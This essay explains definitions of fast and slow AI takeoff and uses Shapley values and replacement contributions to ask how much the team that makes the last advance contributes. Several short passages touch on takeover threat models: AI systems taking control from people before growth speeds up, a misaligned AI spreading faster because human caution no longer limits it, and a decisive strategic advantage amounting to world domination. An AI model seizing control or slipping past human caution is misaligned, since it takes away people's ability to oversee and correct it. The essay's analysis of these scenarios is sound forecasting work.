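# Fast and slow AI takeoff and how the value of transformative AI is divided among its developers

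## What takeoff speed means and what there is to divide

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from clearly useful to far beyond human ability. Researchers disagree about how long that period will last and how sudden it will be. Much of their argument has been about safety, since a short takeoff leaves little time to find and correct faults, but takeoff speed also matters for who profits. Suppose ten teams develop a technology over twenty years, with a different team making an advance every two years. How much of the technology's value goes to the team that makes the last advance?

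How the value of a technology is divided among its developers depends on its *value profile*, meaning how its total value spreads over the successive steps of its development, and on whether the last team can keep the value that appears at the last step. Suppose the technology takes ten advances. If nobody can use the first nine until the tenth arrives, all of the value appears at the tenth, and the team that makes it may be able to charge for all of it. If each advance is useful from the day it comes out, that team has only the last increment to sell, because customers already had most of the value before it started. In either case, another team may copy the result within a month and drive the price down to almost nothing. The most lopsided profile is the *final insight*, a single late discovery that takes earlier systems from little value to very great value.

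### The technology in question

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some researchers prefer a numerical definition. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes one from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who defines it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. With growth ten times faster, about 30% a year, it would double in under three years.

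*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional. AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects, so either could come without the other. A laboratory could keep an AGI to itself for a year without changing the economy, and many narrower systems could together transform the economy although none of them could do everything. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson 2023) lets AGI be either one unified system or many systems working together. This matters for the ten teams because, if AGI turns out to be a collection of parts from different makers, there may be no tenth team, only a firm that supplied the last missing part.

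### Three ways to time a takeoff

"Fast" and "slow" takeoff mean little without a defined start and end, and writers have defined these points quite differently. AI Impacts, a research group that has compared the definitions, calls the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts his clock at human-level machine intelligence and stops it at superintelligence, a level radically beyond human ability. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary from an online reading group on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He models the speed with a simple ratio:

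Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people (and later the AI itself) put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power doubles and recalcitrance halves, progress is four times as fast. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when much else is already in place. This is the same idea as the final insight, and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have argued at length over whether to expect anything like it.

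Christiano measures takeoff speed by economic growth rather than intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be startling to live through. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, reports that he compares it to an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster. A three-year takeoff could well be slow by Christiano's definition, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

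Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point, before AI reaches human level. He measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. He weights each task by its economic value, so a task on which the world spends twice as much counts double. His full report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines the other terms. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, which includes much of a plumber's work as well as an accountant's. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their engineering and routines, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" also means that there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

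Davidson concedes that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% is too low, because a single success such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50% is too high, because AI may already be transforming the economy by then. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so 20% of that labour is worth about $10 trillion a year. He also notes that it would be hard in practice to say what percentage of tasks AI can perform, and that the set of tasks will change because economies keep creating new ones.

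Davidson's starting point is the most useful of the three for studying how the value is divided, because it includes the period when imperfect systems may or may not earn a great deal. Bostrom measures takeoff from when human-level AI already exists, and by then most of the ten teams have done their work.

### A takeoff that is slow and fast at once

Measures of takeoff speed can give different results for the same events. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually for years but makes up so little of the economy that nobody sees it in the output figures until it is close to the transformative level. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post worked out roughly when this would happen. The commenter assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and held human output at 100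 units a year. Whether the takeoff looks fast then depends on how fast AI output grows.

| Year | AI output, tripling every year | World output | AI output, growing tenfold every year | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.01 | 100.01 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 1 | 101 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 10 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

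If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins between years 4 and 5. Over the previous four years, world output rises from 101 to 200, just short of doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so Christiano would call this a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins soon after year 3. By then world output has risen by only about an eighth in four years, so Christiano would call this a fast takeoff.

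Davidson, Christiano and Bostrom can classify the same events differently without any of them being wrong, because they define takeoff speed differently. Suppose that in the tenfold case, AI could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks a decade before it could do the rest, but licensing rules, habit and distrust kept nearly all of it out of use until the end of that decade. By Davidson's measure, this is a ten-year takeoff, toward the slow end of what he thinks likely. By Christiano's, it is fast. If the step from human level to superintelligence then takes six months, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate.

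Kokotajlo doubts that output is the right measure of takeoff speed. He thinks economic figures could miss the event that matters, because AI systems might take control from people before growth speeds up.

### Capability, impact and surprise

The example relies on Davidson's distinction between *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI's abilities grow around the time of AGI, and *impact takeoff*, how quickly its effects grow in some domain. He estimates that the capabilities takeoff will take about three years. He guesses that AI will take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95% of them, provided that the systems do what their makers intend. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures. Workers and organisations that AI is set to replace will try to block it, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions even to systems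 with a good record.

Davidson isn't confident of the order, and the considerations on the other side bear directly on the finishing team. A laboratory with a very good system may prefer to use it for its own research and sell little. Once further improvement slows, the laboratory has good reason to deploy all at once, so the effects could arrive suddenly. Very capable systems might also be good at overcoming the obstacles, for example by honestly persuading regulators to let them work on cures for disease. If the AI does not share its makers' aims, Davidson expects impact to come faster than capability did, because human caution would no longer limit the pace. Within AI research itself, he expects little delay between AI becoming able to do a task and actually doing it.

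For the tenth team, the gap between the two takeoffs is the delay between finishing and getting paid. If capability takes three years and adoption takes ten, most of the revenue comes after the last step, and competitors can use those years to catch up.

*Continuity* is different from speed, although people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably. CeSIA treats it as a measure of surprise. In a continuous takeoff, each system is somewhat better than the last, along a trend that an observer could have extrapolated, while in a discontinuous one, abilities jump away from the trend. All four combinations of speed and continuity are possible. For example, progress could be slow overall, with sudden jumps between long quiet stretches, or very fast without any jumps. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a blog post about his report, compares fast, continuous progress to Mount Everest, which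 is very steep even though each point on its face is barely higher than the point a millimetre away.

Most of the value of transformative AI could arrive late through either a jump or a steep but smooth climb, and the difference matters for how that value is divided among developers. In a jump, most of the value comes from one step, so it makes sense to ask who took it. In a smooth climb, most of the value comes in the last year or two, but no single step is large. One team could take several of the late steps in a row, or five teams could take one each, and the speed of the takeoff alone would not determine which happens.

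### Value created, value captured, and power

*Value created* is the total benefit that a technology brings. *Value captured* is the part that its developer keeps, as profit or power. Suppose an AI system does a piece of work for which a customer would pay up to $100, and the computing costs $10. The system creates $90 of value. A developer with no competitors can charge close to $100 and keep nearly all of the $90. If two rivals sell something almost as good, the price drops toward $10 and the customer keeps nearly all of the $90, although the technology and the value it creates are the same.

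A developer can therefore deserve a great deal of credit and earn nothing, or the reverse. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a later instalment of the reading group, reports Bostrom's view that if enough insights accumulate in open resources, a small team might combine them and complete the work. In that case, the nine earlier teams would have given their share away. Her summary also distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, which matters for any claim about what "the team" gains. The engineers who take the last step may be on salary, while the gains go to shareholders or to a government that intervenes.

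Profit is also different from power over rivals and states. Bostrom calls the extreme form of this power a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Grace points out that great capability does not imply such an advantage. The copies of an AI system might together outproduce humanity, yet no party would dominate if the copies were controlled by thousands of owners with different goals.

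Wealth can even attract force from outside. In the discussion under Grace's post, one commenter suggested that a project good enough at stealing could come to dominate the world by taking what others had created. Christiano replied that he thought it significantly more likely that an economically dominant firm would have many of its productive assets confiscated by force, though he allowed that a rapid and unexpected jump in capability could change this. If he is right, the finishing team's profits depend in part on whether those who command armies let it keep them, so revenue alone doesn't establish the team's strategic position.

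### What counts as finished

AI development has no agreed point of completion, although the discussion so far has assumed one. The milestones people use are some way apart. They include the automated coder, an AI that can do all the programming work of an AI company; AGI; and, more demanding still, AI that outperforms the top human experts in every field. Bostrom's model includes another, which he calls *crossover*, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from outsiders' work on it.

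What developers stand to gain depends on the milestone. An automated coder would sell well to software firms, but its largest use might be internal, speeding up its owner's research. AGI could in principle take on any office job. World domination starts to look less far-fetched only with the expert-beating system. The choice of milestone also changes the length of the takeoff. Davidson's central guess rises from three years to five when he measures from 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research and development instead of tasks in the whole economy.

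The choice of level can also change the winner. The *finishing team* is the developer that first reaches whichever level an argument treats as completion, so a claim about what that team gains has to specify the level. How much the choice matters depends on takeoff speed. Davidson's best guess is that less than a year would separate AGI from superintelligence, unless people chose to go slower. If the milestones are that close together, whoever reaches one first will probably reach the next first too, and it matters little which one counts as completion. If they are several years apart, one company could be first to the automated coder and another first to AGI. The first company would then be a forerunner rather than the finishing team if AGI counted as completion.

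## How to measure the contribution of the last step

People who agree on every fact about a technology's history can still disagree widely about how much the team that completed it contributed. By "contribution" they may mean the value that appeared when the team took the last step, the team's fair share of the credit, or how much sooner the technology arrived because of the team. A small example with round numbers shows how much these measures can differ.

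Suppose three teams each take one step toward a technology worth 100 in all. A step yields value only if the teams have taken all the earlier ones, so the third step is useless to anyone who lacks the second. The value profile lists what each step adds when the teams take them in order:

- **Final insight (0, 0, 100).** Nobody can use the first two steps until the third arrives.
- **Late stages (5, 15, 80).** Early systems find some customers, but most of the value comes at the end.
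- **Gradual (30, 35, 35).** Every step brings a useful product, and the last is no more valuable than the one before.

### The value added when a team acts

The simplest measure is the total value just after a team's step minus the total just before it. For the third team this gives 100, 80 and 35. These are the right figures for an investor who wants to know when the money will come in.

The value each step adds when it is taken is a poor guide to credit, because it depends so much on who goes last. In *Shapley values*, an essay on dividing credit among donors and charities, Sempere (2019) imagines a project that needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Alice waits until Bob has given $1,000, adds the other $1,000 and claims all 15 units. Bob gets no credit, although he gave as much as she did. Similarly, in the final insight case the third AI team scores 100 and the others score 0, although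 all three steps were equally necessary and the third team didn't choose to go last.

The first team could reply that without its work there would be nothing. This is a claim about *counterfactual impact*, the value of the world with a contributor minus its value without that contributor. If nobody else could have taken the first step, the first team's counterfactual impact is 100 in all three cases. The second team's is 100 in the final insight case, 95 in the late stages case and 70 in the gradual case, and the third team's is 100, 80 and 35. Together the teams can claim 300, 275 and 205 in those cases, though there is only 100 to share.

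### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the total without counting any of it twice. If the teams join a project one at a time, each can be credited with the value it adds when it joins. A team's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. Three teams can join in six orders, and in the late stages case the credits are as follows.

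| Order of joining | Team 1 adds | Team 2 adds | Team 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 39.2 | 34.2 | 26.7 |

If the teams join in the order 1, 3, 2, for example, team 3 adds nothing because the second step is still missing. Team 2 then adds 95 because it makes both the second and third steps usable.

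Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the general formula. If N is the set of all contributors and v(S) is the value that a group S can produce by itself, the Shapley value of contributor i is

Sum over all groups S that include i of: [(|S| − 1)! × (|N| − |S|)! / |N|!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Team 3 adds value only when it joins both of the other teams. That case has a weight of 2! × 0! / 3!, or one third, so Team 3's Shapley value is 80 / 3, or about 26.7.

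When steps form a chain, a shortcut is to split the value of each step equally among the teams it depends on. The last 80 depends on all three teams, so each gets 26.7. The 15 depends on the first two teams, so each gets 7.5, and team 1 alone gets the first 5. The same method gives every team 33.3 in the final insight case, and gives team 1 59.2, team 2 29.2 and team 3 11.7 in the gradual case. The last team in a chain never gets more than any earlier team, however late the value arrives.

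The gap is wider with ten teams. If all the value appears at the tenth step, the tenth team adds 100 when it acts but has a Shapley value of 10. If each step adds 10, the tenth team's Shapley value is 1 and the first team's is about 29.

An obvious objection is that most of these orders of joining could never happen, since nobody can take the third step before the first. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes Faigle and Kern's variant of the Shapley value, which allows for such constraints by ruling out some groups of contributors. This can change the shares a good deal. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) considers three people, one with a left glove and two with a right glove each, where only a pair has any value. The ordinary Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove two thirds and the others a sixth each.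 If one of the right-glove owners can't join first, four of the six orders remain, and the shares become a half, a quarter and a quarter.

In a strict chain, only the order 1, 2, 3 is possible, so the variant gives each team the value added when it acts. Excluding impossible orders therefore gives the last team all the credit in the final insight case.

The argument for counting impossible orderings is that even these show how much each step depends on the others. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the measure as an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects. Sempere illustrates the point with a government that vaccinates 30% of a state's ten million people and a charity whose reminders raise this to 35%. The reminders add 500,000 vaccinations but would be useless without the clinics, so the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 and the government's is 3.25 million. The division would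 be the same if the charity had been ready first and waited for the government to build the clinics. This seems right for questions of credit, and the constrained variant only repeats what the timing figures already show.

### The replacement contribution

So far only one team has been able to take each step. If a rival is close behind, the world doesn't lose the technology when the finishing team fails. It gets the technology a little later. The *replacement contribution* counts only the time saved before a rival would have taken the same step:

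Replacement contribution = yearly value of the step × years until a rival would have taken it

If the final insight makes the technology yield 100 a year and the rival is three months behind, the replacement contribution is 100 × 0.25 = 25. If we also treat the other two profiles as yearly amounts, the three measures for the last team are as follows.

| Value profile | Value added when it acts | Shapley value | Replacement contribution, rival three months behind |
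|---|---|---|---|
| Final insight (0, 0, 100) | 100 | 33.3 | 25 |
| Late stages (5, 15, 80) | 80 | 26.7 | 20 |
| Gradual (30, 35, 35) | 35 | 11.7 | 8.75 |

The first two measures grow with every year that people use the technology, while the replacement contribution stays the same. Over twenty years, the final insight case yields 2,000. The last team's Shapley value is then 667, but its replacement contribution is still 25, just over 1% of the total.

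The idea comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Häggström (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*. Bostrom treats a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one, and he values it by the time gained. He grants that even a slightly earlier solution can be immensely valuable if people use it at once or if it enables further important and urgent work. AI could well be such a case. The figure of 25 assumes that the technology yields the same amount every year. If its yield grows with its age and reaches 1,000 a year by the end of the period that matters, a three-month head start adds about 250 to the total over that period.

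Earlier steps have replacement contributions too, and some may be zero. A commenter on Häggström's post gave the example of Google, which at first relied on an algebra theorem that was about a century old. If mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, Google could still have used it in time, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Similarly, an early AI team five years ahead of its rivals may have saved no time if its successors then waited ten years for faster chips.

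### Timing, credit and reward

The claim that "the value lies in the final insight" can therefore be right about when the value arrives but wrong about who deserves credit for it. With a profile of (0, 0, 100), nobody earns anything before the third step, and an investor should plan for that. But this doesn't show that the third team alone produced the 100, which would also disappear if either of the other teams were removed and not replaced.

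A team's earnings can differ greatly from the value it adds. Suppose the technology yields 100 a year and the winner gets exclusive rights for ten years from discovery, during which it can charge users 60 a year. Ignoring costs and interest, it collects 600. Without this team, its rival would have made the discovery three months later and collected the 600 instead. Users gain 10, after fees, from having the technology three months sooner, and another 15 because they stop paying three months sooner. The winner has therefore made the world 25 better off, all of which goes to users, while its 600 comes entirely at its rival's expense.

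The private reward in this example is 24 times the replacement contribution. A team could profitably spend several hundred to overtake its rival and add only 25 in value for the world. But how hard teams race depends on how much of the reward goes to the winner alone.

Mill argues in *The Principles of Political Economy* that land has a price only because its quantity is limited, and that air would have one too if somebody could own it. He was answering economists who thought nature contributes more to farming than to manufacturing, because farmers pay rent for land and nobody pays for the air or heat that a factory uses. A large profit for the finishing team would likewise show that it controls something scarce, but not that it contributed more than the teams before it.

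### Two finishers in the same week

The measures are harder to defend when two teams finish almost together. Suppose team A takes the final step on Monday and team B, working independently, takes it on Thursday. If each team is scored by the value it adds when it acts, A gets 100 and B gets 0. If B had finished four days sooner, the scores would be reversed. A few days shouldn't make that much difference to the scores when both teams did the same work.

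The replacement contribution has a different problem, which is that it can leave out time that developers save jointly. A saved the world three days, worth about 0.8 at 100 a year, and B saved nothing. If they had finished on the same day, neither would have saved any time, and both contributions would be zero. Häggström gives a real case from mathematics, in which two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. He supposes for the sake of argument that without the two groups a proof would have taken another ten years. Each group's contribution is then zero by Bostrom's measure, although together they brought the proof forward by a decade.

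Häggström notes that it's quite normal for two things to be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A hot dog and a bun may each be worthless to him on its own but make a good meal together. He finds this case strange because each proof by itself contains everything of value.

The Shapley value is a better measure when either of two developers would have taken the last step without the other. Sempere applies it to Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at roughly the same time. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have invented it anyway, but a Shapley value of one half. The same method can correct the replacement contribution. If A and B together brought the last step forward by ten years and so saved 1,000, an equal split gives each 500.

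When the Shapley calculation also includes the two earlier teams, the finishers get much less. Team A now adds value only if both earlier teams have joined and B hasn't, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. In the final insight case, A and B therefore get 8.3 each, and the two earlier teams get 41.7 each. Adding a second finisher halves the total credit for the last step, from 33.3 to 16.7, and the other half goes to the earlier teams, whose work nobody duplicated.

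Equal division also applies to harm. Sempere imagines that ten people could each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and that the first release does all the damage, with a value of minus 10 million units. If all ten release it, no one person's release changes the outcome, since the other nine would have released it anyway. Each person's Shapley value is minus 1 million. A laboratory that says "if we don't build it, someone else will" is relying on its replacement contribution, and if every laboratory reasons this way, none of them counts as responsible for the result.

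The winner of a close race doesn't always take everything. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 1,611 races to work out the structures of proteins and similar molecules, in which the losing team had already completed its work when the winner's came out. The losing paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Biologists they surveyed expected the losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winning one, but it actually got 21% fewer.

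Reputation mattered too. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. These results may not carry over to AI companies, since a scientist can cite both papers but a customer often buys only one of two similar products.

### What the Shapley value leaves out

When two teams' contributions are equally necessary for a result, the Shapley value divides the credit equally between them. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show which team did more or what each deserves. Mill thought it meaningless to say how much of an effect each of two equally necessary conditions produced, and he compared this to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting.

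Shapley proved that this convention is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, contributors who add the same amount to every group must get equal shares, and a contributor who adds nothing must get nothing. The fourth condition, additivity, requires that each contributor's share from two projects combined equal the sum of its shares from each. Serrano thinks additivity has less moral content than the other conditions and serves mainly to keep the calculation simple. He adds that Young later derived the same rule without additivity, by requiring that a contributor's share depend only on what it adds to each group.

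None of these conditions involves effort, cost, risk or luck. A team that worked for ten years and a team that worked for a weekend get equal shares if their steps were equally necessary, and many people would call that unfair.

The shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. If the two earlier teams merge, the finishing team's Shapley value in the final insight case rises from 33.3 to 50, although the technology hasn't changed. When Sempere splits the government in his vaccination example into ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000. An analyst could likewise reduce the finishing team's share by counting chip designers, power companies and textbook writers as contributors.

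The Shapley value can also be a poor guide to action. Suppose Alice could instead put her $1,000 into another project that does 10 units of good by itself. If Bob has already paid his half of the shared project, she should complete it, because that adds 15 units. Her half of the credit would be only 7.5 units, so if she used the Shapley value carelessly, she would choose the other project. She should treat Bob's payment as fixed before calculating. A team deciding whether to take the last step is in the same position, since the earlier teams have already done their work.

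The Shapley value is even weaker as a prediction of what teams will be paid. Serrano presents it mainly as an answer to what would be fair, and for predictions he uses the *core*, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away. In the final insight case with one finisher, the teams can produce nothing unless all of them take part, so every division of the 100 is in the core, including those that give the finisher all of it or none. With two finishers, the core gives both of them nothing, because the earlier teams could always drop whichever one asked for a share and work with the other.

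Some bargaining procedures lead to the Shapley value. Serrano describes one by Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposer must leave without a share and take its resources with it, and the remaining players continue bargaining. When the players' strategies ignore earlier offers, the average result is the Shapley value. This result depends on the threat that a departing player will take its contribution with it, but an AI team can't withdraw a step it has already published.

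## Whether one last insight holds most of the value

The value profiles in the last section were only illustrations. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether AI will follow the final insight profile.

### The threshold argument

People who expect a final insight usually rely on three premises:

- Present systems lack something essential. They can improve at one task after another and still be unable to do what a good scientist does.
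- The missing part is small compared with everything already in place, so one team could find it.
- A system that has the missing part soon passes the level of ability at which it can change the world, without spending long just below that level.

AI might pass human level quickly because language models already know far more than any one person and work much faster. Suppose they lack only the ability to form new ideas, keep the good ones and build on them for months without going astray. The first system with this ability would then have superhuman knowledge and speed from the start.

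*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the kind of scenario that people used to infer from such premises, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. If the team could control the system, the team would hold nearly all the value of transformative AI.

The conclusion fails if any premise is false. If the missing part is large, many teams will probably build it over several years, and no single step will hold most of the value. If the part is small but its first versions work badly, customers may still pay for them, and the value will arrive in stages. Yudkowsky himself guessed in a TED talk that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs away, counting only those as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If the number is zero, no final insight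 of that size is left to find.

### Many pieces or a simple core

Yudkowsky defended the threshold argument against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Yudkowsky thought that once researchers were building human-like AIs, more computing power and the AIs' own help would lead to superintelligence. He thought this could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one started counting, but not decades.

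Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that the missing part could be small is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate, he estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our effect on the environment. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he infers that the change that produced humans was fairly small. Yet a brain that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans could also build nuclear power stations.

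*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of a scenario in which a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI. Hanson finds this kind of leap much too uneven to believe. He thinks ability comes from a great many pieces. In his view, the human brain has many useful modules honed by evolution, and most mental tasks need many of them at once. A project that wanted to be much better at learning would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Many people in many places invent these pieces and learn from each other, much as they did during the Industrial Revolution, so the last piece is worth little more than the others.

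Yudkowsky replies that AI has since turned out to be more general than Hanson expected. He points to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do many tasks without separate training for each. If intelligence has a simple core that works in every field, one improvement to the core improves everything at once, and nobody needs to build the thousands of modules one by one.

Language models seem to count against Hanson's claim about modules, since much the same training method produces a system that can translate, write programs and answer legal questions. They fit his account of who contributes somewhat better, because their makers reached this generality with ever more data and computing power and a long list of improvements, many published by other laboratories. A method can be simple and general even if its last improvement isn't worth much more than the earlier ones.

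### The slightly worse version

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) makes an objection that doesn't depend on how minds work. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world.

He supports this by imagining a company that can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to spend $5 billion on an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would have had six months of enormous profits. If so, the team that takes the last step gains only the difference in value between the two AIs.

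Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier versions but denies that they must be worth much. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95% of the ability, and 95% of the ability needn't have 95% of the effect. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane weren't machines that flew 80% slower. The first nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and earlier experiments had produced little net power.

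In a nuclear pile's chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of each generation divided by the size of the one before. Yudkowsky compares factors of 0.999 and 1.001. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 billion. A 0.2% difference in the factor gives the second pile nearly 500 million times as many neutrons.

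A threshold like this can be detected in advance, though. Below the critical point, a pile still multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1 / (1 − factor), which is 10 times at a factor of 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. Physicists with a neutron counter could therefore see the threshold coming, although nobody could have sold electricity from the pile. AI developers could likewise see steady signs of an approaching threshold without earning steady income before they reach it.

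Christiano doesn't think the chimpanzee comparison helps Yudkowsky much, because evolution selects for whatever helps an animal reproduce, and other abilities, such as doing science or building machines, can change suddenly as a side effect. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so if a simple change would make their product ten times better, they'll probably find it early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake.

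Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows that somewhere among the possible designs for a mind, a small change brings a wide range of new abilities. He argues that AI researchers could come across that change whether or not evolution was selecting for it. Alexander nevertheless thought the comparison deserved little weight.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work gives another reason for caution about the idea that one last insight holds most of the value. He argues that humans owe their power mainly to culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. If culture was the crucial threshold, language models may already be largely past it, since their makers train them on a large part of what people have written.

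### How thoroughly the industry searches

Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about how well the industry looks for valuable steps. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a useful test because both accept that it was a large advance. Yudkowsky notes that it broke the trend in Go with little new technology compared with earlier AI. Christiano thinks such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where only individual programmers had worked, and he estimates that this one was equal to a few years of progress. He wouldn't expect the same in an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research, because it would already have found the easy gains.

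Yudkowsky doubts that spending is spread so evenly. He thinks many inventions begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, total spending on transport was enormous, but hardly any of it went on machines like theirs. Similarly, somebody could spend $1 billion on the crucial path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if the industry was spending trillions on other kinds of AI.

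Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something important that can be known but that few people know. Christiano's prediction requires that no such secret remains by the time AGI is near. Yudkowsky concedes that this could happen, as it more or less has in chip manufacturing, where competitors invest heavily in many small improvements. But he doesn't think it should be the default assumption.

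If Christiano is right about the search, an insight worth trillions will usually follow one worth hundreds of billions. But if the search has gaps, the team that finds the last insight may be one that looked where nobody else did. Large AI budgets make it unlikely that researchers have missed an easy improvement to language models, but they are weak evidence against a breakthrough from a quite different design that only a handful of people are working on.

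### What happened with other technologies

History can at least show how often technologies jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, looked for sudden advances in technologies ranging from bridges to explosives. The researchers collected promising cases from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each case, they chose something measurable, such as the height of the tallest building, and projected its past growth forward.

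They measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the increase of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

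| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88 |
| Large jumps | 39 |
| Jumps both large and robust | 14 |
| Trends with a large, robust jump | 12 |
| Separate events behind those jumps | 10 |

At least one large, robust jump occurred in 32% of the trends. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Because the researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped, AI Impacts treats the 32% as a rough upper limit for similar trends.

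This is weaker evidence for the threshold argument than it may seem, because one feature of a product can leap ahead without the product becoming much more valuable. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that trends in single features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was roughly 400 years ahead of its trend, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years.

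Even nuclear weapons are a mixed example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. This was one of the largest jumps in the study, and it came from a new physical process with a threshold, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But the bombs weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. The study didn't try to measure their strategic value.

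The history of flight supports Yudkowsky less than his example suggests. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, and at first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when Alcock and Brown did so in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for crossing the ocean did jump when aeroplanes passed a threshold in range, but by then the Wright brothers' insight was sixteen years old, and a different team set the record.

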